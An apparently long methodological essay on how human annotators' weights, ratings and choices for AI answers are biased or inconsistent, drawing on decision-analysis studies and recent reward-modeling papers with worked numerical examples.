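Her values are the same in both cases. But if she keeps the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 for the second set, ten points of correctness count as much as a hundred did before, so each point is worth 20 points of style instead of 2. Suppose answer A is 2 points more correct and answer B is 30 points better in style. By her own values, A's lead in correctness is worth 4 style points, so B should win. With the unchanged weights, that lead is worth 40 style points, so A wins.

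### How far people adjust

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney called paying too little attention to ranges "the most common critical mistake", according to Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*. In an early test, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, asked 24 students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute, asked for new weights, and explicitly told the students to take ranges into account. Twenty students gave two usable revisions each. Of these 40 revisions, 19 went in the right direction and one was the right size.

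The required changes were mostly small, so the researchers tried a more direct test with 69 other students. They described a buyer choosing between cars that got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, who gave mileage a weight of 0.667 and the heaviness of the car 0.333. If an invention then doubled every car's mileage, the weights should become 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students who were asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. In the other group, whose instructions implied that a change was needed, 14 students changed the weights in the wrong direction and seven in the right direction, though the researchers suspected that their wording had confused people.

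Some of those "wrong" answers may have been sensible. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student who thought about fuel bills therefore had a reason to *lower* the weight on mileage. The answer of 0.8 is right only if every extra mile per gallon is equally valuable, as it was in the buyer's scores. This doesn't justify the answer of the 24 who said that nothing should change.

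Two later studies compared methods of eliciting weights. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that weights changed too little with the range under both of their methods, but the shortfall was smaller when they estimated weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments. According to Baron, people weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation, which ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days.

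- With direct weights, people simply said how important each attribute was. Doubling the range of vacation days didn't raise its importance.
- With swing weights, they judged one improvement as a fraction of the other, for example that going from 5 to 25 days was worth a fifth of the $10,000 raise.
- With trade-off questions, they lowered the top salary until the raise was worth exactly as much as the extra vacation.

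Swing weights and trade-off questions both worked better than direct weights. Fischer thinks this is because they make people compare one improvement with another. Direct weighting lets people answer from a general sense that salary matters more than vacation.

Von Nitzsch and Weber's range sensitivity index measures how much of this adjustment people make, from 0 if they leave their weights alone to 1 if they adjust fully. The index uses odds, w/(1 − w). The annotator's odds on correctness should fall from 2 to 0.2. With an index of 0.62, they would fall by 62% of that difference, to 0.88. The index values below are Fischer's, as reported by Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The other two columns apply them to the annotator.

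| Method | Index | Weight on correctness | Style points per correctness point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.37 | 8.7 to 6.0 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | 0.47 | 8.8 |
| Direct weights | 0.12 | 0.64 | 17.8 |
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.67 | 20 |

These figures are only illustrative, because Fischer doubled a range, while the annotator's shrinks tenfold. Still, they show that an index that seems decent can leave a large error. Even with trade-off questions, the annotator would overvalue correctness at least threefold. Von Nitzsch and Weber's average index was 0.34 in Monat's table, although Monat also describes their typical adjustment as about half of what the theory requires.

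Trade-off questions also have a drawback. In Fischer's data, they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. Baron describes a further refinement, in which people invent both improvements themselves. For example, an annotator might name a gain in correctness and a gain in style that she considers equally valuable. The refinement reduced the insensitivity further, probably because people weren't shown a range that could prompt a stock answer.

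People show the same weakness when they name prices. In a study that Baron cites, people would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that prevented three times as many injuries. This is another reason to be careful with the payment amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected. If people price a dangerous error only slightly above a trivial one, the amounts won't show how much worse the dangerous error is, which is the information they were supposed to add.

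Bad weights often do little damage. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights produced a different winner from the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. I would not expect a reward model to be as tolerant of bad weights, because training pushes a chatbot toward whatever the weights overvalue.

### Fixed scales

Monat proposes using a fixed scale instead of adjusting the weights. The scale's endpoints come from the decision maker's wider experience and don't change when the options do. Similar options then get similar scores, and the weights can stay the same.

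Monat gives the example of a buyer who assigns price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs from the cheapest of the three to the most expensive, the cheapest car wins easily, although it is worse in every other way and saves only $200. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62. On a fixed scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score almost the same and the best car wins.

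In an experiment with 42 students and staff, everyone's fixed-scale scores put three similar cars in the order Monat considered correct. With swing weights and stretched scales, six people's scores favored a car that was $100 cheaper than another but slightly worse in mileage and style. Monat chose these cases to show the weakness of stretched scales, so they don't show how often it matters. Fixed scales have a range problem too. People's idea of a terrible price ran from $22,000 to $60,000. A more extreme endpoint makes real price differences smaller on the scale, so people who choose one should give price more weight, but Monat didn't test whether they do.

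Rating forms for AI answers usually have fixed scales. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on the same five-point scale for every prompt. If a 4 for correctness means the same thing on every prompt, a developer can use one set of weights for all of them, and range insensitivity does no harm.

The problem can return if annotators spread similar answers across the scale, a habit that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list as the range equalizing bias. None of the studies above tested this with AI answers, and the available indirect evidence points the other way, since Bansal and colleagues' raters bunched most answers near the top of the scale.

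The developer can also do the stretching by standardizing scores before combining them, a common step in statistics that divides each score by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 2 points in a batch of answers and style has 20. After standardizing, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 make one point of correctness worth 20 points of style, so the developer has repeated the annotator's mistake. A developer who standardizes should recompute the weights from how much one raw point of each is worth.

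### Equal weights, split attributes and proxies

Three other weighting biases could affect the rubrics that AI judges use to score answers. This is an inference, because the evidence for all three comes from decision analysis.

People asked to weight the items in a list tend to give them all similar weights, which analysts call the equalizing bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) suggest that people start from equal weights and adjust too little, as in anchoring.

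If so, the length of the list matters. For example, the annotator might get only halfway from equal weights to her proper weights of 2/3 for correctness and 1/3 for style.

| Items on the form | Weight on correctness | Total weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, style | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Correctness, tone, layout, concision | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Splitting style into three items can make it outweigh correctness. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found this splitting bias with several weighting methods in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. They gave people three objectives, divided into three to six attributes, and the more finely divided objectives got significantly more weight. The bias was somewhat smaller with methods that inferred weights from overall judgments.

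Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that group averages drift toward equal weights and can't show that any individual is biased. If half of a group weights two attributes 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half does the reverse, the average is 0.5 each, a weighting that no one in the group holds. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a later experiment, which found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. The results suggest that people's numbers mostly convey which attribute ranks higher, and only partly how much higher. These are good reasons to doubt that everyone overweights split attributes. They are less reassuring for a developer who averages over annotators, because the average goes into the reward model.

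A rubric can have the same problem even when no psychological bias is involved. If each item earns one point, and the rubric has one item for accuracy and four for formatting, formatting gets 80% of the points. Formatting is easier to split into separate items than "the diagnosis is right". Reviewers should therefore add up the points for each underlying goal before looking at single items.

Stated weights are also a poor guide to which items decide the result. In Yang and colleagues' legal study, documents of different quality got the same score on most criteria, so only the remaining criteria separated them. This is fine if the documents really were equal on the tied criteria. But if those criteria were too crude to detect real differences, the scores left out qualities that the rubric was supposed to count.

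The last of the three is the proxy bias. An analyst who can't easily measure the health effects of a power plant may measure its emissions instead, and people then give emissions more weight than they would give health. The likely equivalents in a rubric are length as a stand-in for completeness, or the number of citations as a stand-in for accuracy. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend weighting the real objective and working out separately how well the proxy tracks it. If going from the shortest answer to the longest typically raises completeness by 25 points out of 100, length deserves a quarter of the weight that completeness would get. (Whether trained reward models overvalue length is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

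### Learning the weights from choices

A developer can estimate weights from choices between answers instead of asking for them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, do this with a public Anthropic dataset. Their reward model takes the text of each answer plus four measurements: its length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is to the prompt. Training on the choices sets the weights for all of these. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models given only the text scored below 0.74, and the best model with the extra measurements scored 0.84.

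Annotators didn't have to say how important length is, so they couldn't forget to adjust for its range. But the four measurements are mostly proxies, and the weights show what accompanied winning in this dataset, which may differ from what annotators valued. Length also has no single weight, because the model lets its effect vary with the text. The study improves prediction but doesn't test whether the weights would stay the same with a different set of answers.

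In principle, importance weights should follow how much the options differ. If one point of correctness is worth two of style, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to enough choices will recover that ratio whether the answers differ by 10 points or 100. This only works if people trade the two off at the same rate regardless of what else they have seen, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

Baron reviews experiments in which people rated whole options and researchers worked out the trade-offs afterward. Some found that the range of options made no difference to the trade-offs, except on attributes like exam grades, where a score means little unless people know the spread. Others found that it did, even for something as concrete as an apartment's distance from campus. In Baron's own experiment, 53 people said how much extra they would pay for a CD player or television at a nearer store. The television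 prices were three times as high as the CD player prices, and the implied value of an hour's travel roughly doubled, although it should not depend on the price of the item. By analogy, an annotator might overlook a factual error in a long answer that she would penalize in a short one.

In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) asked 1,603 people to rank four small work contracts. Two contracts never changed, one paying 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other 2.70 for 12. The other two, one obviously good and one obviously bad, widened the range of either pay or effort. These extra contracts shouldn't affect how people rank the fixed pair, and they didn't when the contracts involved only pay and one kind of task. When the researchers added two more kinds of task, people gave extra weight to whichever attribute had the wider range. They did the same with the simple contracts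 under time pressure.

Other experiments have found the opposite. In one that Bondi and colleagues describe, a wider range of prices made a given price difference look smaller, and the average participant would pay about 17% more. Stated weights that don't adjust to the range have a similar effect, since keeping a weight fixed while the range grows makes each point count for less. To explain the conflict, Bondi and colleagues suggest that people judge differences relative to the range when the options are simple, but focus on whatever varies most when they have too much to consider.

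AI answers have many attributes and annotators often hurry, so the second pattern seems more likely. If the answers in a pool varied a lot in length but little in accuracy, length would then get more weight than annotators would give it on reflection. How easy an attribute is to judge may also matter. Yeung and Soman (2005), in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, found that when the ranges of two attributes both widened, preferences shifted toward the option that was better on the attribute that was easier to judge.

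The pool matters even if annotators are perfectly consistent. If answers differ by up to 10 points in correctness and up to 100 in style, as in the earlier example, and differences of every size are equally common, correctness overrules style in only 5% of pairs. In 1,000 choices, about 50 show an annotator giving up style for correctness, and a few careless clicks among those can badly distort the estimate. The reward model may later have to score answers that differ by 80 points in correctness, using a weight learned from very little evidence.

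Developers can fix that second problem by adding pairs in which one answer is more correct and the other is more stylish. They could also use these pairs to test whether the pool also changes people's trade-offs. One group would first judge answers of similar accuracy, while another judged answers ranging from excellent to badly wrong. Both groups would then judge the same correct-versus-stylish pairs. If their choices differ, the weights depend partly on the pool.

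## How often does the same annotator give the same answer twice?

Researchers usually check labels by measuring agreement between annotators, which is how often two people give the same answer to the same item. Test-retest agreement is how often one person gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions.

A developer can ask annotators the same question twice to find out whether they disagree because they have different preferences or because they have none. Two people with firm but opposite tastes never agree with each other but always repeat their own answers, while two people who flip coins match each other, and their own earlier answers, half the time. Agreement between annotators is low in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish them. If people's answers vary independently, the members of a group can't, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves,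 so any gap between the two rates comes from stable differences between people.

### Four checks

| Check | What the annotator judges | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | The same item again, displayed the same way | No settled preference, or carelessness |
| Swapped order | The same two answers with their positions exchanged | Position attracts clicks |
| Reworded items | The same content or question in different words | She is reacting to the wording |
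| Cycles | Three answers, two at a time | No single ranking lies behind her choices |

Asking people the same question again later takes time and money, so *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes measuring self-agreement by transitivity, which fails when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Annotators never see the same pair twice, so they can't answer from memory. But the check needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and such a cycle can reflect real preferences. Someone might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for warmth, and C to A for brevity.

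Tests that swap the options' positions or change the wording need plain repeats as a baseline, as do comparisons of ratings with choices. An annotator who always clicks on the left repeats all her choices when a pair is shown again in the same order, and none when the order is swapped.

### Sixteen people, two weeks apart

Few researchers report self-agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 omit the time between the first and second annotations. In most of the others, annotators repeated items within one session, when they may have remembered their earlier answers. Two papers tested different intervals, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew.

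Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test with 50 items from each of four tasks. Sixteen crowd workers labeled every item twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
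| Does this word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Annotators disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier answers 25.8% of the time. So roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between annotators would probably have appeared even if they had all had the same leanings. The gap between the two rates was largest when annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, which many researchers treat as an objective question.

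The researchers deliberately picked items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so these rates are probably lower than for ordinary items. None of the tasks involved choosing between AI answers.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two measures together would explain why people disagree about a given item.

| Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Proposed explanation | Share of items |
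|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Straightforward item | 40.0% |
| Low | High | Subjective item | 14.5% |
| Low | Low | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | 36.5% |
| High | Low | Systematic errors or changing values | 9.0% |

The idea is sensible, but their experiment didn't support it. Two researchers read the items on which people had been inconsistent or had disagreed, and labeled them subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These labels had no significant relationship with the two agreement rates. But the labels were a weak test of the idea, because the two researchers often disagreed, with agreement scores between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. For now, a developer can use the table to decide which items to look at, but not to work out why people were inconsistent or disagreed on them.

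An annotator who has learned something should change some of her answers, so a changed answer isn't always a mistake. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies how annotators' competence develops by comparing their labels for the same texts before and after their main annotation work. Changes can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled them, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the text in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were similar but started one step apart.

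### What a repeat rate says about single labels

Suppose an annotator gives her usual answer to a pair with probability p. She repeats herself if she gives the usual answer both times or the unusual one both times:

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If an annotator's repeat rate is 80%, and her errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, then the probability p that a label matches her usual answer is (1 + √0.6) / 2, or about 89%.

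The 89% figure is the best case, because errors are probably more common on some pairs than on others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If her careful answers never change, an 80% repeat rate means she judged 60% of the pairs carefully and guessed on 40%, since half of the guesses repeat by luck. Half of her guesses also match whichever answer we call her usual one, so only 60% + 20% = 80% of her labels match. The true figure lies between 80% and 89%, depending on how unevenly her errors are spread across pairs.

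By the same reasoning, an annotator who has a true ranking of three answers but gets each comparison wrong with probability e produces a cycle with probability e × (1 − e). This is half the probability that she changes her answer when asked the same comparison twice.

| Repeat rate | Labels matching her usual answer | Cycles, if errors are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 50% | 25% |
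| 68% | 68% to 80% | 16% |
| 74% | 74% to 85% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% | 5% |

The middle column is also the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting her single labels from her usual answer to every pair. To do better, it would also need information about what made her waver, such as which answer was on the left.

The 68% repeat rate in the table comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. People repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%), but only 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, but it suggests that asking how strong a preference is helps identify stable choices, even if the act of choosing exaggerates that strength.

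The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" choices, and it predicted 72.8% of them. This is better than it sounds, because people repeat these choices 73.9% of the time, which puts the ceiling on the model's accuracy somewhere between 74% and 85%. The comparison is rough because the form also offered "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat.

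Noisy labels can still give a developer a reliable estimate of a group's overall preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't, where 1 is perfect. Averaging cancels most individual errors but doesn't remove biases that annotators share.

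### Judging annotators by their repeats

Liu and colleagues propose monitoring preference annotators by repeating questions. This compares each annotator with herself, which avoids a problem with the usual alternative of having an expert check a sample of the labels. When an expert checks the labels, a careful annotator looks careless if her tastes differ from the expert's.

The model assumes that careless people guess at random. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer would make the same choice every time and look fully committed. If the vendor also pays a bonus for consistency, it rewards annotators for adopting such a rule.

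*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that combines an annotator's self-agreement and agreement with others into one reliability score, using a weight the developer chooses. Combining them can hide a distinction that the separate measures show. With equal weights, an annotator who agrees with herself 95% of the time and with others 55% of the time scores 75%, the same as one who scores 75% on both. The first probably has firm, unusual preferences, while the second is less sure of hers.

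### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

In an ICML 2026 paper, Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses in AI feedback into four categories to separate real preferences from other responses. They illustrate the categories with cases from PRISM in which one person gave different ratings to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt.

| Category | Example from PRISM | Cases | What to do with such responses |
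|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude them or give them less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or carelessness | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
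| Genuine preference, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on them |

The 44 cases don't show how common any category is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how many identical cases received similar ratings. The inconsistent share would be half if there were 88 identical cases in all, but a tenth if there were 440.

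The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it, which partly explains why all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in that category. But people may have had reasons for some of these ratings. PRISM users rated answers during conversations, so someone who gave "You're welcome" a 50 may have been annoyed by the advice that came before it.

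### Two rates that don't fit together

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to similar items. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that software can compare. In PRISM, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%). Yet they also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs.

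The pooled inconsistency rate can be much lower than the median person's rate if a few people contributed many pairs and were unusually consistent. Suppose one person has 90 pairs and is inconsistent on 9, while four others each have 5 pairs and are inconsistent on 3. The pooled rate is 21 out of 110, or 19%, but the median person's rate is 60%.

The paper's appendix suggests a different explanation. There, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits that pool much better, as does the reported average rating difference of 23.7 points. If only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least 58 points on average to produce that figure, whereas the 44 identical cases differed by 35.

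The larger pool apparently matches prompts without requiring similar answers. PRISM users often rated several answers to one prompt, and someone who rates one answer 80 and another 40 can do so consistently because she prefers the first. If most of the 43,933 pairs are of this kind, the 56.4% is a poor measure of inconsistency. The paper doesn't explain how the two pools relate, so this is a guess.

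Even the 19.9% isn't a clean test-retest result, because people were rating different answers in more than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs. The prompts were identical in 135 of those pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65.

High similarity between embeddings doesn't guarantee that two texts are equivalent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a newer embedding model with human judgments of whether AI answers meant the same thing, and found a correlation of only 0.417. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

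### Rewording a harmful request

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). But they judged that the prompts in four of the seven pairs differed in how harmful they were, so many of those rating differences were reasonable.

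The other three pairs are a better test of rewording because one researcher judged that the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. People's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases.

| Request | Average ratings of the two versions | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5 of 100 people |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 20 of 90 |
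| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 22 of 91 |

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One is about ignoring alarms to increase reactivity rapidly, and the other is about maximizing power output. People rated the first 14.9 points higher on average, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage. Without that pair, the rate falls to 25 of 190, or 13%.

In the app pair, the averages were almost identical, so people who rated the first version much higher roughly balanced those who rated it much lower. This could mean that the wording affected people differently, but ordinary inconsistency would produce the same result. Only a repeat of the identical prompt could distinguish these explanations, and PluriHarms has none. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey of rewording, but its 15 participants are too few to settle the question.

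### Who gets filtered out

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Without repeated items, the researchers had to define inconsistency another way. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

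A low ratio means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme similarly. But Li and colleagues built the dataset to range from benign to clearly harmful requests, so a careful annotator should give different ratings to prompts on the same theme. Someone who gives every prompt about privacy a 90 without reading it gets a perfect score for that theme.

The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. Some of this might be a ceiling effect, since people whose ratings are near 100 have little room to vary.

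Dividing by each person's own variance only partly corrects for this. Suppose a lenient annotator rates three violent prompts 40, 60 and 80, and two milder prompts on another theme 10 and 30. A harsher annotator sees the same differences but rates everything 40 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, so she gives the violent prompts 80, 100 and 100, and the milder ones 50 and 70.

| | Lenient annotator | Harsh annotator |
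|---|---|---|
| Variance within the violent theme | 400 | 133 |
| Variance of all five ratings | 730 | 450 |
| Inconsistency on the violent theme | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Inconsistency on the milder theme | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The harsh annotator looks more consistent on violence only because her ratings are already at the top of the scale and can't go higher. She looks less consistent on the milder theme, so the overall effect depends on how many prompts she rates at or near the top. Comparing annotators with the same average rating would show whether the link still holds.

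The 18.6% also needs correcting. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing from only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). These percentages add up to 18.6%, which is probably how the paper reached its figure, though it doesn't show the calculation. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changes about 11% of verdicts.

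Part of that 11% may have nothing to do with consistency. Keeping a random half of the annotators could also flip some close verdicts, and the paper gives no random-half baseline. Keeping the harsher half will push some prompts over the threshold of 50 even if its members are no more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering this way improves a reward model.

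The taxonomy is still useful because the four kinds of response need different remedies. The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 is also a reason not to treat every rating as a preference. But the data don't show how often ratings fail to reflect preferences, and they give developers little reason to discard annotators whose ratings vary within a theme.

### Steady misreadings

Consistent answers can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants to know which responses help distressed users, but an annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She'll pick the response with more facts today and next week, whichever side of the screen it's on, and even if the question is reworded as "Which response assists the user more effectively?" Her choices will also contain no cycles, because she ranks the responses by their number of facts.

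Ghafouri and colleagues recognize this limit. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and checking whether groups respond differently to the same items. Comparing groups won't reveal a misreading that everyone shares, but an interview might.

The four checks also miss biases caused by the response mode, such as the prominence effect, because these recur every time people answer in that mode.

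## What can asking in two ways show that asking once cannot?

Decision analysts often measure the same preference in two ways and compare the results to catch biases that come from how people are asked to answer. This is called method triangulation.

In *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001) had 20 people rate health conditions from 0 (no impairment) to 100 (blind and deaf). Nineteen put blindness at 50 or higher. But 19 of the 20 had just said that going from blind to blind and deaf was worse than going from healthy to blind, which puts blindness below 50. The instructions had told them to keep the two judgments consistent, but at least 18 people contradicted themselves, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

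### What analysts do with a mismatch

Suppose an analyst asks the renter two matching questions, one answered in pounds and the other in minutes.

| Question | Her answer | Implied weight on rent | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What rent would make the near flat as good as the far one? | £1,150 | 0.73 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 27.3 |
| What commute would make the middle flat as good as the far one? | 46 min | 0.55 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 45.5 |

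Scale compatibility could explain the gap, since rent gets more weight when she answers in pounds. *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* describes a similar problem. People fill in a missing value to make two options equal, then take that answer as given and adjust the other option. The two answers should imply the same trade-off, but they differ in a consistent direction.

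The classic advice is to point out the discrepancies to the respondent and repeat parts of the interview. It comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's decision-analysis textbook, as quoted by Baron and colleagues. Keeney and Raiffa expect this to work because people are usually unsure of some answers and can revise those to reach a set that "does not violently contradict any strongly held feelings".

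The analyst could also average the two weights, which makes the middle flat win by 65.9 to 63.6. Averaging removes the bias only if it is equally strong in both directions. Philippe Delquié's *Bi-Matching* instead has people adjust both attributes at once until the options feel equal. In four experiments, the resulting trade-offs fell between those from the two one-way questions, and the answers seemed to contain less random error. But even with this method, people gave the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching.

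In *Using a Bayesian Approach to Quantify Scale Compatibility Bias*, Anderson and Hobbs (2002) estimated the bias instead of assuming that it cancels out. They asked fisheries experts in the Lake Erie basin for trade-offs, then fitted a model in which each answer reflects the expert's weights, a scale compatibility bias and random error. For most experts, the bias was large and in the predicted direction.

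Another option is to run the analysis with both answers and see which conclusions hold throughout the range between them. The near flat loses at every weight from 0.55 to 0.73, so the renter can rule it out. The other two tie at a weight of 0.67, so the renter only has to decide whether saving £100 a month is worth a commute 15 minutes longer. *Preference Programming* reviews methods that work with this kind of incomplete preference information and finds that they can outperform conventional analysis when elicitation takes a lot of time or effort.

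Montibeller and von Winterfeldt say most analysts use a simple method, such as swing weights, and check the results against a few trade-off questions.

Some evidence suggests that showing people the discrepancies in their answers helps. In another experiment, Baron and colleagues interviewed 22 people who judged health conditions by rating them and by person trade-offs, which ask how many people would have to be cured of one condition to do as much good as curing ten people of a worse one. The interviewer pointed out contradictions *within* each method and asked people to fix them if they could do so honestly. Nearly everyone was willing to try. Afterward, the average difference *between* the methods fell from 0.187 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1.

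The gain is modest, but nobody had coached people to make their answers to the two methods match. Most of it came from people giving lower ratings, and the researchers already thought that ratings were too high. In earlier research, people's ratings had implied that a nearly painless cyst on the hand was a twelfth as bad as death. In a third experiment, with 60 students, correcting contradictions in students' answers to one method also reduced contradictions in their answers to the other, compared with a control group. The students may have clarified their values, or they may just have learned the arithmetic rule that the interviewer was checking.

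### Separating noise from the response mode

An annotator who picks answer A but rates B higher may have made a mistake. To find out how many mismatches such mistakes can explain, a developer has to repeat some items within each mode (choosing and rating) and some across the two modes.

Let e_c be the probability that a choice departs from her usual preference, and e_r the same probability for a rating. If the errors are independent and the mode makes no difference, a choice and a rating disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

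expected disagreement = e_c × (1 − e_r) + e_r × (1 − e_c)

If choices err 10% of the time and ratings err 15% of the time, and the errors are independent, the two should disagree in 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90, or 22%, of cases. If the developer observes 30% disagreement, these errors don't account for the other 8 percentage points.

The error rates come from the repeats. If R is the share of repeated judgments that reverse,

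e = (1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2

If choices err 10% of the time, they reverse in 18% of repeats, and if ratings err 15% of the time, they reverse in 25.5%. Under the same assumptions, noise alone should make choices and ratings disagree at a rate between those two figures.

The 8 points understate how often the mode changes which answer people favor, because an error in either judgment can hide a real change. If the mode changes the favorite in a share m of pairs, then

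observed disagreement = 0.22 × (1 − m) + 0.78 × m

An observed rate of 30% gives m = 0.08 / 0.56, or about 14%.

The calculation requires the same people, the same display and similar time gaps between the two judgments in all three comparisons (choice with choice, rating with rating, choice with rating). It also requires a rule for ties, and the simplest is to count only pairs with a winner both times. A fair amount of data is also necessary, because with 100 pairs in each comparison, the standard error of the 8-point excess is about 5.5 points, so the excess could be chance. With 400 pairs in each, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points.

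A less obvious weakness is that the formula treats every pair as equally error-prone. Suppose people guess on 20% of pairs when choosing and on 30% when rating, and never err on the rest. Repeats would then reverse 10% of choices and 15% of ratings, and the formula would predict 13% disagreement between the two modes. Actual disagreement would be 15% if every pair people guessed on when choosing was also one they guessed on when rating, and 25% if there was no overlap. Disagreement above the formula's prediction can therefore also arise because some pairs are hard to rate and others are hard to choose between, even if people favor the same options in both modes.

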